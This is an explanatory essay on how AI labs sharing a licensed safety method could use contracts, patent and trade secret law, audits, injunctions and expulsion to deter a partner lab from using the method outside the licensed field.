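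Trade secret cases are easier to prove when somebody takes files. Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, accused an engineer of downloading more than 14,000 files before he went to work with Uber, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. But a company that sues a rival has to connect the rival, and not just the employee, to the secret. xAI failed to show that OpenAI had induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate its secrets, according to *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (Chen, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file the same claims again.

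The labs' contract also has to cover what researchers remember. Technology companies often include a residuals clause, which lets staff use general knowledge that stays in their unaided memory. If the contract lacks one, a researcher who spent a year on deception monitors might never be able to work on B's assistant without risking a breach. But the clause could also allow that researcher to remember that the method works best with fresh comparisons every week and apply that to the assistant.

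A reasonable compromise would be a narrow clause that covers general skills but excludes the steps of the method, its settings and anything a person memorised on purpose. The clause should also state that it grants no patent licence, or B might argue that remembering the method entitles it to use the patent. Each lab could keep its project researchers off assistant training for six months after they leave the project. The labs should not promise not to hire one another's researchers, because the Justice Department treats such promises between competitors as potential crimes unless they are ancillary to a legitimate project.

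### Training abroad

Suppose the records show that B used the method in a data centre in Norway. B carried out none of the patented steps in the United States, so the patent owner would have to rely on section 271(g), which covers products made by a patented process.

Section 295 could help with the proof. If the patent owner shows a substantial likelihood that B made the product by the patented process, and has tried reasonably but unsuccessfully to find out what process B used, the court presumes that B used the patented one, and B has to prove that it did not. This rule suits lab A's problem well, but it applies only if a trained model counts as a product.

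The main obstacle is *Bayer v. Housey*, which limited section 271(g) to physical goods. Housey owned patents on tests for whether a substance activates or blocks a protein, and it accused Bayer of running the tests abroad and using the results to develop drugs in the United States. The Federal Circuit treated the test results as information and held that the tests had only identified the drug, not made it.

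B would say the same of its model's weights. The owner could reply that weights function like a machine. *CNET v. Etilize* (2007), in which a federal trial court in California accepted that an electronic catalogue could be a product under section 271(g), gives that reply some support. The owner's position is still not strong, and it would be even weaker if B kept the weights in Norway and sent American customers only the assistant's answers.

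The contract can avoid this problem by forbidding out-of-field training anywhere in the world. The federal trade secret statute can also apply to conduct abroad if the offender is an American company, or if an act that furthered the misappropriation took place in the United States.

### When does cheating pay?

If B cares only about money, a penalty deters it when

chance of proof × penalty > gain from cheating.

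Suppose using the method outside the licensed field would earn B an extra $50 million. There may be a 40% chance that A becomes suspicious, a 50% chance that it then gets the relevant records, and a 25% chance that the records and testimony are good enough to prove the breach. The overall chance of proof is 5%, so the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter B.

No likely court award comes close. If a judge set a reasonable royalty of $20 million and tripled it, B would expect to lose only $3 million. The threat may be even weaker, because A may decide not to sue. Once A suspects out-of-field use, it has a one-in-eight chance of winning. If the usual award is $20 million and the case would cost $5 million, A would spend twice the $2.5 million it could expect to recover.

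The labs cannot fix this by writing a $1 billion penalty into their contract, because American courts enforce agreed damages that reasonably estimate a loss, but not a sum meant to frighten the other side into complying. Raising the chance of proving a breach is more practical. If regular audits raised it to 60%, the penalty would only have to exceed about $83 million. The labs could agree on $100 million and record how they had estimated the harm, which would make a court much more likely to enforce it.

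A large penalty is dangerous if the evidence is poor. Suppose the contract treated a failed distillation test as proof of a breach and set the penalty at $100 million. Rawat and colleagues found five false accusations in 19 in their hardest setting. At that rate, an honest lab would expect to lose $26 million, compared with $100,000 at a rate of one in 1,000. A cautious lab might refuse to join at the higher rate but accept the lower one. Test results should therefore trigger an audit rather than a payment.

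### Audits, injunctions and expulsion

An audit could easily harm competition. Whoever checks Lab B's training records has to see its data, its unreleased models and perhaps its plans for the next year. Lab A would be eager to see all of this, but Lab B would have good reason to refuse, and sharing product plans between rivals carries an antitrust risk.

The labs should therefore hire an independent auditor. The auditor would read the records on B's premises, take no copies, and tell A only whether B had complied and, if not, which model was involved and roughly how much B had used the method. Courts use similar arrangements in patent cases, where outside lawyers and experts can read a company's source code but its competitors' engineers cannot. The auditor should inspect some training runs chosen at random, since B would otherwise know that only a suspiciously good model would attract attention.

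Audits are much better than the outside tests at identifying a method. But if the labs defined the field of use vaguely, an auditor who finds that B used the method on its assistant may still be unable to say whether that was a breach.

An injunction would be the most valuable remedy if A could get one in time. Since *eBay*, a judge must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest, and these may favour B once millions of people rely on its assistant. Withdrawing the model might make those people less safe if the method has made it more honest than its predecessor. A judge would more readily forbid further training with the method, but B would keep the benefit of the training it had already done. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models they built with improperly obtained personal data, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021. That was a settlement with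 a regulator, so a private company could not count on the same result.

The other labs can expel B from the venture without a court order. If B expects future improvements and shared data to be worth another $40 million, expulsion adds that much to the penalty. The contract should say that B's existing obligations survive expulsion, or B could escape the field limit by getting itself expelled. The other labs would also need fair procedures and good evidence. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, but it left room for stricter treatment where a group has market power or controls something competitors need. With 70% of the assistant market, the three labs could not assume lenient treatment.

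Lab C might also hesitate to vote for expulsion because B would keep the method and its commercial model but stop receiving the project's safety improvements.
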